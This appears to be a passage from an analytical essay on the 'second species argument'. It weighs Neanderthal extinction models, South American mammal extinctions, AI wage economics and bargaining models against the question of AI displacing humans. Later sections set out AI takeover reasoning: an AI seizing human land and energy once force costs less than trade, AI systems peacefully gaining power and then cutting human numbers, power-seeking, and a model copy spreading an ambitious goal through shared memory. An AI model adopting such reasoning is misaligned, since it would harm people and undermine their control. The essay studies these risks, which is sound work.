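To apply these equations to the Neanderthals, researchers need to know how far the two populations depended on the same places and resources. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) estimated this from the locations of dated archaeological sites and simulations of the Ice Age climate. For each population, a computer program identified the conditions its known sites had in common, then mapped everywhere else with similar conditions. The study repeated this for three periods: a mostly mild one from 43,300 to 40,200 years ago, a severe cold spell until 38,600, and another mild period until 36,500.

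In the first two periods, the areas that suited Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped broadly. In the third, the climate became warmer and wetter, which should have given Neanderthals more territory, judging by where they had lived during the cold spell. Instead, their range shrank to the Mediterranean while modern humans spread over most of central and southern Europe. Banks and colleagues concluded that climate could not explain the contraction and that competition with modern humans probably did.

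The study's weak point is that only five Neanderthal sites represent the final period. In its own tests, a random map had a 6% to 14% chance of matching those sites just as well. The dates are also a problem, because the final period begins 38,600 years ago, and most researchers now think the Neanderthals had gone by then. If the newer dates are right, the five sites may be older than Banks and colleagues believed, and the comparison with the climate of that period would no longer hold.

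A larger simulation from 2020 also supported competition as the cause. Axel Timmermann's team at the Institute for Basic Science in South Korea combined migration, interbreeding and rapid climate change in one model and compared the results with archaeological and genetic data, Archaeology Magazine reported. The institute's announcement, published in Popular Archaeology as *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, concluded that only competition could explain such a rapid disappearance.

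Climate had harmed Neanderthals before, but they had recovered each time, so it is hard to blame climate alone for their disappearance. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, note that in Germany their numbers may have been at their highest just before modern humans arrived. Researchers also disagree about how much habitat the Neanderthals had. Fotiadou and colleagues estimate that the area with a suitable climate shrank over tens of thousands of years to a low point about 65,000 years ago. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, a study from 2025, instead describes a population that fell while the area of suitable territory stayed stable or grew. It suggests that the population fell because Neanderthals lived in scattered groups that could not reach the better land or one another.

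If modern humans had an advantage, it could have been tiny. In 1989 the anthropologist Ezra Zubrow calculated that a difference in mortality of about 2% could have eliminated the Neanderthals in some 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The physicist Flores found an even smaller difference in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* (1998). In this model the two populations have the same birth rate and share the same limited food and land, but modern humans have a slightly lower death rate. For a lifespan of 30 to 40 years and an extinction that took 5,000 to 10,000 years, the difference in death rates is between 0.3% and 0.8%.

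Flores's figure is probably too low, because the "extinction time" in the formula is only the time it takes for the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans to fall by a factor of about 2.7. Going from equal numbers to one Neanderthal for every 10,000 modern humans takes about nine times as long. For that to happen in the same period, the difference in death rates would have to be roughly 3% to 7%, which is still small.

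The demographic model in *Living on the edge* is similarly sensitive to small changes. If the survival of the youngest children falls by 0.4%, the Neanderthals die out in 10,000 years. If it falls by a little under 1.5%, they die out in less than 2,000. No archaeologist could detect such a difference from bones and stone tools. The model is also evidence against a continent-wide epidemic. A disease that cut infant survival by 10% would have ended the Neanderthals much faster than the archaeological record suggests, and they lived so far apart that an infection might have wiped out some groups without reaching the rest. Their low density is also a reason to doubt that violence killed them off across Europe, although violence could have destroyed local groups.

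### A smaller group with better tools

The standard equations treat carrying capacity as fixed, but people can raise it by learning better ways to hunt, store food or keep warm. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) therefore makes carrying capacity depend on each group's level of culture. Larger populations produce more innovations, and a richer culture supports a larger population. Because of this feedback, groups with the same abilities can stabilize at either a small population with simple technology or a large one with advanced technology.

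In a model by Gilpin and colleagues, a small group of modern humans with a higher level of culture could displace a larger population of Neanderthals, even if the two species were equally intelligent. This was more likely when populations grew faster than cultures changed, which would leave the Neanderthals little time to catch up. It was also more likely when the strength of competition depended on the gap in culture. Marcus Feldman, one of the researchers, said the model does not require a mutation that changed the human brain (Stanford News, *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers*, 2016).

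Wakano and colleagues extended this model across space. Their version tracks how many people have a useful skill, such as making the small stone blades that modern humans fitted into composite tools, rather than an overall level of culture. Children learn the skill from a randomly chosen member of their own group, some people forget it and a few rediscover it. Once enough people in an area have the skill, its carrying capacity jumps.

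*The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano, 2026) uses a version of the model in which competition can lead to extinction. Both species have identical abilities. A given area can support 20 people without the skill or 50 with it, and a is 0.5. When neither group has enough skilled people, both persist at about 13 each. But once modern humans reach 50, the pressure they put on the Neanderthals is 0.5 × 50 = 25. That is more than the 20 Neanderthals the area could support without competitors, so the Neanderthals die out. In the earlier example, both groups survived with the same value of a because their carrying capacities were nearly equal.

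In this model, modern humans spread in two waves. The first is sparse and coexists with the Neanderthals for a long time, and the second, with a dense population and advanced culture, replaces them. This fits the several thousand years between modern humans' early arrivals in Europe and the Neanderthals' disappearance. Kumata and colleagues found that a narrow corridor between two regions barely affects the first wave but can delay or stop the second. So Neanderthals might have survived longer in one region than another because of a mountain pass, even if the people on either side had the same abilities.

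Kumata and colleagues, however, assume this head start. In their simulations, modern humans begin at high density with the advanced skill and Neanderthals begin without it. Archaeologists dispute whether this was true. Kolodny and Feldman point out that in the Levant, before the replacement, the tools of the two populations were indistinguishable. They also suggest that the burst of new tools and art in Europe may have been a result of the two species meeting, rather than the reason one of them prevailed.

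### Replacement with no advantage

Kolodny and Feldman simulated what would have happened if neither species had been better at anything. Their simulation starts with two regions, Africa, full of modern human bands, and Europe with the Levant, full of Neanderthal bands. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another random band from the same region replaces it. Occasionally a band from Africa moves to Europe, where it has the same chance as any other band of replacing one that dies out. The simulation runs until one species is gone.

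In neutral replacement, one population replaces another through chance and migration, although neither has an advantage. If migration goes only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals always lose in this process, because new bands of modern humans keep arriving even if earlier ones die out, while nobody can replace the Neanderthals once they are gone. In a Europe with 100 bands, the descendants of a single newly established modern human band have a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over the continent. After 300 such independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 95%.

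Migration in both directions makes the result less certain, but modern humans are still strongly favored. With ten times as many bands in Africa as in Europe, Neanderthals outlasted modern humans only about 10% of the time, even when each European band was ten times as likely to send out migrants. The odds were even only when each European band was a hundred times as likely to do so.

Kolodny and Feldman then checked whether chance alone would have taken too long to replace the Neanderthals. If Europe could support 5,000 people in bands of 50, and the overlap with modern humans lasted 12,000 years, chance would have been too slow only if an average territory changed hands less than once in about 500 years. It seems likely that hunter-gatherer territories changed hands more often than that, although nobody has measured the rate for the Ice Age, and the figures Kolodny and Feldman use for comparison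 come mostly from settled farmers.

This model is neutral only about the qualities of individual bands, since it gives modern humans a larger homeland and a steady flow of migrants. It also assumes that the two species wanted the same territories. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues dropped that assumption too and asked whether Neanderthals could have died out without any competition from modern humans.

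Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 over 10,000 years. Their software, which conservation biologists use to estimate the risk to endangered species, models births, matings and deaths year by year. They gave the Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, so that nothing in the model made them inferior.

Inbreeding alone was rarely enough to wipe out a population. If Neanderthals carried as many harmful genes as modern humans do, only populations of 50 were at risk. Some Neanderthals did live in groups about that small. The genome of one from Chagyrskaya Cave in Siberia suggests a community of no more than 60, and the parents of another Siberian Neanderthal were about as closely related as half-siblings. But inbreeding would have had to destroy a hundred or more such groups, one after another, to wipe out the species.

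A different problem of small populations, which biologists call the Allee effect, was more dangerous. When individuals are scarce, they have trouble finding mates and helpers, so they have fewer children. Vaesen and colleagues described it with this formula:

share of women giving birth each year = p₀ × N/(N + A)

Here p₀ is the share in a population large enough to avoid the problem, N is the population's size and A is the strength of the effect. The researchers set p₀ at 33%, or one birth every three years. For a population of 1,000, an A of 301 reduces the share to about 25%, or one birth every four years, and the population then died out in all ten simulations. Intervals between births among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so the four-year interval that led to extinction in the model is not extraordinary.

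That makes the explanation possible, but nobody has estimated A for Neanderthals or any other humans. The explanation also doesn't account for the timing, since Neanderthals had lived in small populations for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a run of bad years may not come for a very long time. They add that modern humans may have hastened the extinction just by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another.

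Currie and Meneganzin object to the idea that the Neanderthals' small population could have caused their disappearance on its own. If cold had reduced the game, or newcomers had occupied the best valleys, the Neanderthals' low numbers would be part of how the cold or the newcomers destroyed them. They also reject the argument that researchers should prefer a model in which neither group has an advantage until someone disproves it. A simpler model is useful for comparison, but its simplicity is not evidence about what happened 40,000 years ago. This seems right, and it applies to Kolodny and Feldman's model too. Anyone who attributes the replacement to migration still has to explain why Africa had more people to migrate.

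### Absorbed or outcompeted

A population can also disappear by absorption, without its members dying early or having fewer children. If they have children with newcomers for long enough, their descendants eventually belong to a mixed population whose ancestors mostly came from elsewhere. The group's family lines continue, whereas in competitive exclusion they mostly end, but in both cases Neanderthal skeletons stop appearing in the archaeological record.

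Amadei and colleagues built a mathematical model of absorption in which small groups of modern humans, from a much larger population, repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities of constant size. They tracked genes that had no effect on survival. Each arrival reduced the Neanderthal share of these genes, and mating then mixed the genes without changing their overall proportions. In the model, modern human genes replaced almost all the Neanderthal ones over 10,000 to 30,000 years.

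A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If newcomers make up 1% of the parents in every generation, the Neanderthal share of the genes shrinks by 1% each time. That share would fall to 2% after about 390 generations, or nearly 10,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. With a third as many newcomers, it would take almost 30,000 years.

Other researchers had earlier proposed that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals through interbreeding. In a simulation of 1,500 generations, both groups ranged more widely as the climate changed and met more often, and the more numerous modern humans gradually absorbed the Neanderthals. ASU News' *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* reports that the model also predicted the low level of Neanderthal DNA geneticists have found in living people.

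That DNA proves that the two populations interbred, but not that they did so often. *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans* presents a model in which the populations could have exchanged just one pair of individuals about every 77 generations, or roughly 2,000 years, and still produced the 1–4% of Neanderthal DNA in people outside Africa. Wakano and colleagues also cite simulations in which even a little interbreeding at the edge of an expanding population left far more Neanderthal DNA in modern humans than people actually have. The researchers who ran them concluded that something had kept the two groups from mixing freely.

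DNA from late Neanderthals is a further problem for the absorption model. If modern humans had been diluting Neanderthal communities for thousands of years, the last generations should have had a lot of modern human ancestry. All 22 late Neanderthals in the comparison by Fotiadou and colleagues had Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA. Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues sequenced the nuclear genomes of five late Neanderthals in 2018 and found no sign of recent modern human ancestry. The samples are few and come from a handful of caves, so absorption may have happened elsewhere, but it looks weaker as an explanation for the whole continent than it does from the mathematics alone. The time absorption requires is also long for Europe, unless it includes the earlier contacts in the Levant.

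Several of these causes may have worked together, in different proportions from place to place. Shao and colleagues simulated Neanderthals, modern humans and people of mixed ancestry as separate groups on the Iberian Peninsula. They first used climate data, along with 99 Neanderthal and 66 early modern human sites, to estimate how well each area suited each population. The simulated people then moved, had children and died depending on local conditions and crowding.

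In the simulation, Neanderthals in Iberia lived mainly in refuges near the coast, and their numbers were already falling when modern humans arrived. A severe cold period around 50,000 years ago had probably hastened the decline. Modern humans then spread quickly into Cantabria, on the northern coast, where they met the remaining Neanderthals. Mixed ancestry of 2–6% was possible there, although no fossil or genome has yet confirmed that the two groups interbred in Iberia. A single cause for the Neanderthals' disappearance across Europe is unlikely if those in Germany were at their most numerous when modern humans arrived, while those in Iberia were already dying out.

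### Was intelligence the cause?

Superior intelligence explains why modern humans replaced the Neanderthals only if modern humans were more intelligent, their intelligence helped them survive or multiply, and that advantage decided the outcome. None of the evidence rules this out. Many archaeologists still think that modern humans had better technology and perhaps better minds. After modern humans took over, population densities in many parts of Europe rose two- to tenfold, people settled in places where nobody had lived before, and art became much more common.

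The direct evidence for a difference in intelligence is thin, however. Kolodny and Feldman find no unequivocal evidence of one in comparisons of genes or skulls. Currie and Meneganzin cite ornaments and signs of symbolic behaviour at Neanderthal sites from before modern humans reached Europe, so Neanderthals did not simply copy these from modern humans. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* adds that Neanderthals had a flexible diet and complex technology, and grew at much the same pace as modern humans. The full range of new tools and art did not appear in Siberia, East Asia and Australia until 10,000 to 20,000 years later, although modern humans had spread there too. If superior minds had produced this culture and the culture had driven the expansion, modern humans should have brought it with them.

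Even a real advantage might not have decided the outcome, because luck can outweigh a slight difference in survival when populations are small. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that chance would have dominated if the advantage was no more than about 1 in 10,000, and perhaps even at 1 in 100 where only a few hundred or a few thousand individuals met.

How far the Neanderthals' disappearance supports the second species argument depends on its cause. If modern humans won because they had a richer culture, the more capable group did win, provided capability includes tools and numbers. But a larger or better-equipped group might also win with exactly the same minds as its rivals. If the Neanderthals died out because of small numbers and bad luck, they are not an example of displacement by a superior species.

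Future discoveries could help show whether modern humans had an advantage or the replacement was neutral. If they had a strong and lasting advantage, their numbers should have risen fairly steadily once they were established, whereas under neutral replacement they could have become common in a region and then declined again. At least one group, the people of Zlatý kůň, did not last, but we can't tell from a few bones whether they were a handful of families or a large part of the local population. Kolodny and Feldman expect ancient DNA to help, because signs of early interbreeding probably mean that both species were once numerous in the same place.

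## Does a more capable group always displace a weaker one?

Moravec supported his warning about robots with an example from prehistory, which Joy reprinted. He wrote that after the isthmus of Panama joined North and South America, northern mammals with "slightly more effective metabolisms and reproductive and nervous systems" moved south and eliminated almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. If this were right, a small advantage could be enough to displace a whole continent's animals. Palaeontologists have since found that the process was much slower, and that some of the southern animals may have died out without meeting their supposed rivals.

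### What happened to South America's mammals

Animals were crossing between North and South America long before the land bridge was completed about 3 million years ago. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, collected 325 records of such crossings from 87 studies. Crossings were continuous from about 15 million years ago and became much more common in the last 5 million years, as the climate cooled. The earliest crossing is listed at 23 million years ago, but that date is shaky. When a study gave only a geological epoch, the reviewers recorded the epoch's start and end dates, and the Miocene began 23 million years ago.

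Northern mammals eventually did better in the south than southern mammals did in the north. *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) used nearly 20,000 fossil finds to test four possible reasons: northern mammals migrated at a higher rate, they split into more new kinds once they arrived, the north had more kinds of mammal that could migrate, or southern mammals died out faster at home.

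Migration rates were about the same in both directions, and the migrants diversified at similar rates. The big difference was in extinction. During the Pliocene, from 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago, native genera (groups of closely related species) died out in South America at a rate of 0.32 per genus per million years, compared with 0.18 in North America. The number of native genera in South America fell by 52%, so fewer were left to go north when migration peaked.

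Nobody knows what caused these extinctions. Southern South America was becoming cooler and drier, and a meteorite hit the Pampas shortly before 37% of the region's genera disappeared, about 3.3 million years ago. Northern predators may also have killed off hoofed animals that had not evolved alongside them. In Azar (2020), *QnAs with Juan Carrillo*, Carrillo adds parasites and diseases as possible causes and suggests that several causes combined. He says the old explanation that southern mammals were less competitive is oversimplified.

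Competition is a particularly doubtful explanation for the extinction of the sparassodonts, southern predators related to marsupials. Their extinction rate had been high since about 16 million years ago. *No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which a sabre-toothed sparassodont and two northern sabre-toothed cats lived. One cat lived in similar climates, but nobody has found its fossils in Argentina, where the sparassodont lived. The other cat lived in South America, but mostly in different climates. The study had only 6 to 12 fossils of each species from the key period, so it cannot rule out competition. The Conversation's *South America is filled with mammals of North American origin* is more definite, and describes the northern carnivores as moving into territory that the previous occupants had already left.

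The example therefore gives Moravec little support. The southern mammals also fared better than he suggested. Only 45% of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, and nine known genera of sloths and anteaters had reached North America by the middle of the Ice Age. Northern predators may still have caused some of the extinctions. Most of the fossils come from temperate regions, so evidence from the tropics could change these conclusions. Carrillo calls the cause of the extinctions an open question in *The puzzling history of South American mammals*.

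### Resources, hunting and habitat

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued in *Noema* magazine in 2023 that superior intelligence does not decide which species die out. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, and many of them were presumably more intelligent than plants. The researchers knew of no species other than humans that had wiped out a less intelligent one.

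Richards and colleagues wrote that when one species does cause another's extinction, it competes for the same resources, hunts or over-consumes the other species, or changes the environment until the other can no longer live there. They argued that none of this applied to AI at the time. People supplied its energy, chips and networks, it could not physically hunt anyone, and its carbon emissions were tiny compared with those of construction and transport. They expected a superintelligent AI to recognise that it depended on humans and to protect them, because it would need them as much as people need oxygen-producing plants.

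The Devonian example shows that a species can destroy more intelligent ones, which is compatible with the second species argument. That argument requires only that a large enough advantage in ability is sufficient for dominance, and the example can't test this because plants had no such advantage. Being needed by a more capable group also gives a weaker one only limited protection. Farmers depend on wheat and cattle and keep both from dying out, but they decide where both live and how many there are. If AI needed humans in the same way, humans might survive without controlling their future.

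Richards and colleagues said their own objection would fail if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres all ran without people, because a superintelligent AI might then decide that humans were unnecessary. They thought this was a long way off, because robotics was developing more slowly than software, and expected people to have chances to intervene along the way. An AI with its own supply chain could threaten humans by any of the three routes. It would need land, metals and energy, its factories could make weapons, and it would have no need to keep the air or water fit for people.

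AI already competes with other uses of electricity and chips, but it does not yet compete seriously for anything people need to stay alive. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. AI companies also compete with phone and computer makers for memory chips, which pushes up prices. Land is much less of a constraint. A thousand data centre sites of ten square kilometres each would take up an area equal to less than 0.1% of the world's cropland. People still do the buying and run the mines and factories.

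### Work that does not pay for food

A party strong enough to take what it wants may still do better by trading. The economic principle of comparative advantage explains why this can be true even when one side is better at everything. Suppose a machine and a person can each spend a day writing reports or cleaning rooms:

| | Reports in a day | Rooms in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 |
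| Person | 1 | 10 |

In the time each takes to clean one room, the machine could write ten reports and the person a tenth of one, so the person has a comparative advantage in cleaning. If they trade one report for each room, the person can spend the day cleaning ten rooms and receive ten reports, instead of writing one. The machine's owner gets ten clean rooms for ten reports, instead of giving up the hundred reports the machine could have written in the time it would take to clean them.

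Now suppose that anyone can rent such a machine for $50 a day. It cleans a room for 50 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than that per room, and the person earns at most $5 a day. That buys a hundred reports, which a machine produces for five cents each. But if food and shelter cost $15 a day, the person has a job but cannot live on it. If the machine's rent falls to $10 a day, the person's wage falls to at most $1.

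Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model of the economy to explain why this might happen to everyone who works for a living:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

- Y is total output and A is the level of technology.
- L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and W is land.
- The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. They determine how much each input contributes.

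In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which in this model is a × Y/L. If AI can do every job a person can do, each new AI system adds to L. Suppose c is 0.1, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same. Output then grows only about 500-fold, because land is fixed, and the wage halves. Technology would have to become twice as productive to keep the wage where it was.

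Barnett thinks that AI could speed up invention enough to keep wages high for many years, but not forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In an economy of humans alone, wages cannot stay below the cost of food for long, because workers starve and labour becomes scarce. Once AI can replace those workers, wages can fall as low as the cost of running the AI. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

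*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more optimistic. It argues that people are imperfect substitutes for AI and that the owners of AI will spend some of their gains on things humans can produce, so humans are unlikely to be replaced as horses were. But it acknowledges that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not that it will pay enough to eat. *On comparative advantage and AGI* raises the question of how people who own no capital would then survive. Barnett answers that they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Moravec, whose economics has held up better than his palaeontology, similarly predicted that robots would price people out of the necessities of life unless governments taxed the robots' output.

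### Why humans do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans often point out that humans do not trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) thinks ants could do work worth paying for, contrary to the usual assumption that they have nothing to sell. They could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks behind walls or keep other insects off crops. A colony of a million eats about two kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace estimates that for $5 a day, such a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs.

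Grace concludes that humans don't trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them. Nobody can tell ants what to clean or promise them sugar in return, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise. AI and humans can already communicate, so they could make simple agreements even if humans could not follow an AI's most advanced ideas.

The comparison is weaker on usefulness, because ants can do many things that people can't, while AI may eventually do everything that people can. Grace accepts this but expects it to take time, and suggests that humans might keep some niche uses after AI becomes very powerful. Even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If people could tell ants that honey was waiting in the garden, the ants would leave the house and nobody would need to poison them.

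This last trade is better for the ants than poison, but they still lose the house. How much they can get for leaving also depends on how hard they would be to remove. A powerful AI could deal with humans in the same way, paying them to give up land or control whenever that took fewer resources than force. Humans would be displaced peacefully and might even be comfortable.

### When fighting costs too much

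Comparative advantage shows that two groups can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that this does not rule out one side doing even better by killing the other and taking what it owns. The likely losses from fighting may prevent this, even between animals that never trade.

A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* brings up the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals so often settle disputes without serious injury. A male stag, for instance, will often give way to a rival without a fight. In the standard version, two animals want something worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury costs C. A Dove makes a display but retreats if the other attacks. Their average payoffs are as follows:

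| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If V is 10 and C is 40, two Hawks that meet lose 15 each on average. Hawks do well when they are rare because they mostly meet Doves. As they become more common, they meet each other more often and their advantage shrinks. The population settles when a share V/C of the animals, here a quarter, are Hawks. Both types then average 3.75 per contest, so neither can spread further.

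Intelligence may not help much in such contests. In the related game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, even a clever opponent has no good choice but to swerve. A weaker group could in principle protect itself with a threat it had made impossible to withdraw, but it would risk having to carry out the threat.

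The Hawk-Dove game explains why few contests end in death, but not how the loser could keep what it had. A stag that gives way survives but loses the chance to mate. The basic game also assumes that the two animals are equally good at fighting, whereas in the second species argument one side is more capable.

Bargaining models of war allow for unequal strength. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, the stronger side has a 70% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. The stronger side can expect 60 from a war and the weaker side 20, so both would prefer any agreement that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 to war. If the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 95%, the weaker side can expect to lose 5 by fighting, so it would be better off peacefully giving up everything in dispute.

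*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this kind of model to AI with broadly human abilities and argues that two common causes of war are especially likely here. One is poor information, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. If the stronger side in the example believes it would win 90% of the time and the weaker side believes the chance is 50%, the stronger side will demand at least 80 and the weaker side will offer at most 60. The other cause is that neither side can guarantee that it will keep its promises. A side that is growing stronger may demand a better deal later, which gives the other side a reason to fight while it still can.

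### Law, care and indifference

Shared laws could make promises easier to trust. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AI could then make many small exchanges, each worth more than a fight, and either side would lose future business by cheating. The article also identifies many ways catastrophic conflict could still happen. Barnett makes a similar proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), arguing that an AI with legal ways to pursue its goals would have less reason to deceive people.

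Law might protect humans even if their labour were obsolete and they lived entirely on income from their property, a scenario Guive imagines in *The case for AI property rights*. AI systems that took this property would weaken the rules that protected their own, so they might respect human ownership even if they neither liked nor needed humans.

This works only if AI systems cannot easily separate human property from their own. People have often respected property within their own group while taking it from outsiders. A rule that protected only AI owners would be just as simple as one that protected everybody, and AI systems might trust it just as much. Guive's argument is stronger where human and AI property is hard to separate, for example where humans and AI systems hold shares in the same companies and have lent each other money.

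A stronger party may also leave a weaker one in place because it cares about it, as people care about mountain gorillas, but this gives the weaker party no control. Indifference can also leave a species unharmed, but only while the stronger one has little use for the same places. Most deep-sea creatures live as they did before humans existed, because until recently people wanted nothing from the deep sea. Chimpanzees, however, get caught in snares that people set for other animals.

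### Barnett's case for coexistence and the Neanderthals

In a July 2024 comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Barnett combined several of these reasons into an argument that does not assume that AI is weak or that it shares human values. He argued that an AI that wanted something humans did not want could earn money by selling its services and then buy what it wanted. Conquering the world would take more resources and be riskier, because humans would fight back, and so would every AI that expected to lose from the conquest. Barnett also doubted that AI systems would unite against humans, and thought any future world war would more likely set one alliance of humans and AI systems against another.

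Erich Grunewald replied that the same reasoning would have predicted the Neanderthals' survival. Violence was risky for modern humans too, the Neanderthals had strong reasons to resist, and modern humans often fought one another. The Neanderthals still went extinct, and Grunewald thinks this was largely because of what modern humans did. AI systems might similarly compete with people for land and energy, and might have a larger, faster-growing population.

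Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence when it lives beside a more intelligent one, but said the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is rather weak. Barnett rejected the claim that the more intelligent population will by default develop goals that lead to the other's extinction unless the two share the same values. A single extinction cannot establish that claim.

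Grunewald's example is also less certain than the reply implies, since researchers still dispute how much modern humans contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. But it exposes a gap in Barnett's argument, which is mainly about the costs of *violent* takeover. In ecologists' equations for competition, one population can drive another extinct just by using the same food and land, without anyone deciding whether to fight. In Barnett's favour, nobody has found evidence that Neanderthals and modern humans had contracts, courts or property that both recognised. If Barnett is right that such institutions make peaceful trade attractive, the Neanderthals could not have benefited from them.

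If AI systems lawfully came to own almost everything, Barnett would consider that much better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself. But Owen Cotton-Barratt, who took part in the same discussion, worried that AI systems that had gained power peacefully might decide that humans used too many resources, reduce their rights by legitimate means and then cut their numbers, leaving a few in something like a nature reserve.

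### When displacement follows

A stronger party that cares only about its own interests has reason to seize what a weaker one holds when the gain is greater than the value of the resources used to take it plus the value of the trade it would lose. Suppose that human land and energy are worth 100 to an AI, trade for human work is worth 60, and taking everything by force would use resources worth 50. The AI is then better off by 10 if it leaves humans in place. If automation reduces the value of that trade to 5 and the resources needed for force to 20, the AI is better off by 75 if it takes everything. Its goals are the same in both cases, so its good behaviour in the first would be poor evidence of what it would do in the second.

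A stronger group has reason not to displace a weaker one if the weaker group can still do something that would be hard to replace, can still inflict serious damage, or owns property that can't be taken without endangering property the stronger group values. Real concern for the weaker group could matter more than all of these, but it would have to last after the group stopped being useful.

Prices can displace a group without anyone making this calculation when the group lives on its wages, machines can do its work more cheaply, and other buyers can pay more for the land and energy it needs. But in Barnett's model, the thousandfold growth in labour and capital that halves wages also raises the income from land about 500-fold. Landowners could live very well on that income for as long as the courts recognised their ownership.

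## Is AI enough like a rival species for the comparison to hold?

The last premise of the second species argument is that AI will in effect be another species. Its proponents don't think AI is alive, and one population can displace another without much resembling it, so most differences between computers and animals don't matter here. A difference matters if it affects how fast AI can grow in numbers or influence, what goals AI systems pursue, or how much control people have over that growth or those goals.

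### AI and animals compared

| | Animal species | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Evolution, with nobody directing it | People design and train them |
| Reproduction | Members have young, at a rate their bodies limit | People copy them, at a rate the supply of computers limits |
| Inheritance | Genes, plus some learning from others | Everything the model has learned, which developers can edit |
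| Drives | Those that helped ancestors leave descendants | Those that training happens to produce, plus users' instructions |
| Dependence | Food and habitat | Power, chips and data centres that people run |
| Boundaries | One body and one mind per individual | Many copies of one model, which may share a memory |

The way AI reproduces makes displacement more likely. In models of the Neanderthals' disappearance, a difference in death rates of a few per cent could decide the outcome. AI has no natural rate of growth, so it could outgrow humans by a far larger margin. For now, though, operators run copies of a model only because somebody pays for the work.

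The effect of inheritance depends on who controls the copying. Because copies are exact, a dangerous habit could reach every copy in a day. Carlsmith notes that people can edit artificial systems much more easily than brains, so a correction could spread just as fast, but only if the developers noticed the habit and still controlled the copies.

AI's lack of animal drives makes displacement less likely, but perhaps not by much. Animals compete for food and territory because ancestors that failed to compete left fewer descendants, and AI has no such ancestry. But people displaced gorillas largely as a by-product of wanting other things. Carlsmith's central hypothesis is that an AI that plans well would have reason to gain and keep power whatever its goal, because power is useful for most goals. Such an AI could compete with people without hunger or ambition, but it would need large goals of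 some kind, which was the premise Ngo was least confident about.

AI's dependence on human-run supply chains makes displacement less likely for as long as it lasts.

The boundaries between individuals are harder to judge. Copies of one model have the same dispositions, so they might cooperate more readily than people do, and a fault in one is probably present in all of them. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes how one copy might adopt an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance, and pass it to others through shared memory or continued training. Gorillas can't take on each other's aims this way. But different companies' models have different owners, training and users, and may have no common interest to unite them against humans. Calling them all one species assumes that they would end up on the same side. That assumption would be much safer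 if one model did most of the world's work than it is with many competing models.

### Chimpanzees had no say in human evolution

Carlsmith considers the difference in origin the most important one, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. They couldn't choose which of our ancestors had children or notice halfway through that something was going wrong. But people choose what text an AI system learns from, which behaviour earns a reward in training and which version goes on sale. If a trained model turns out to lie, its developers can return to an earlier version and train it differently.

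Carlsmith writes that humans will control many aspects of how they "build and empower" new agents. Control over empowering them matters as much as control over building them, because a company that has failed to give a system good aims can still refuse to connect it to a bank account or a power grid. The comparison would be fair only if chimpanzees had bred humans from stock they chose, tested each generation, and decided which humans could leave the enclosure. Those chimpanzees might still have lost control, but we couldn't infer that from what happened to real chimpanzees.

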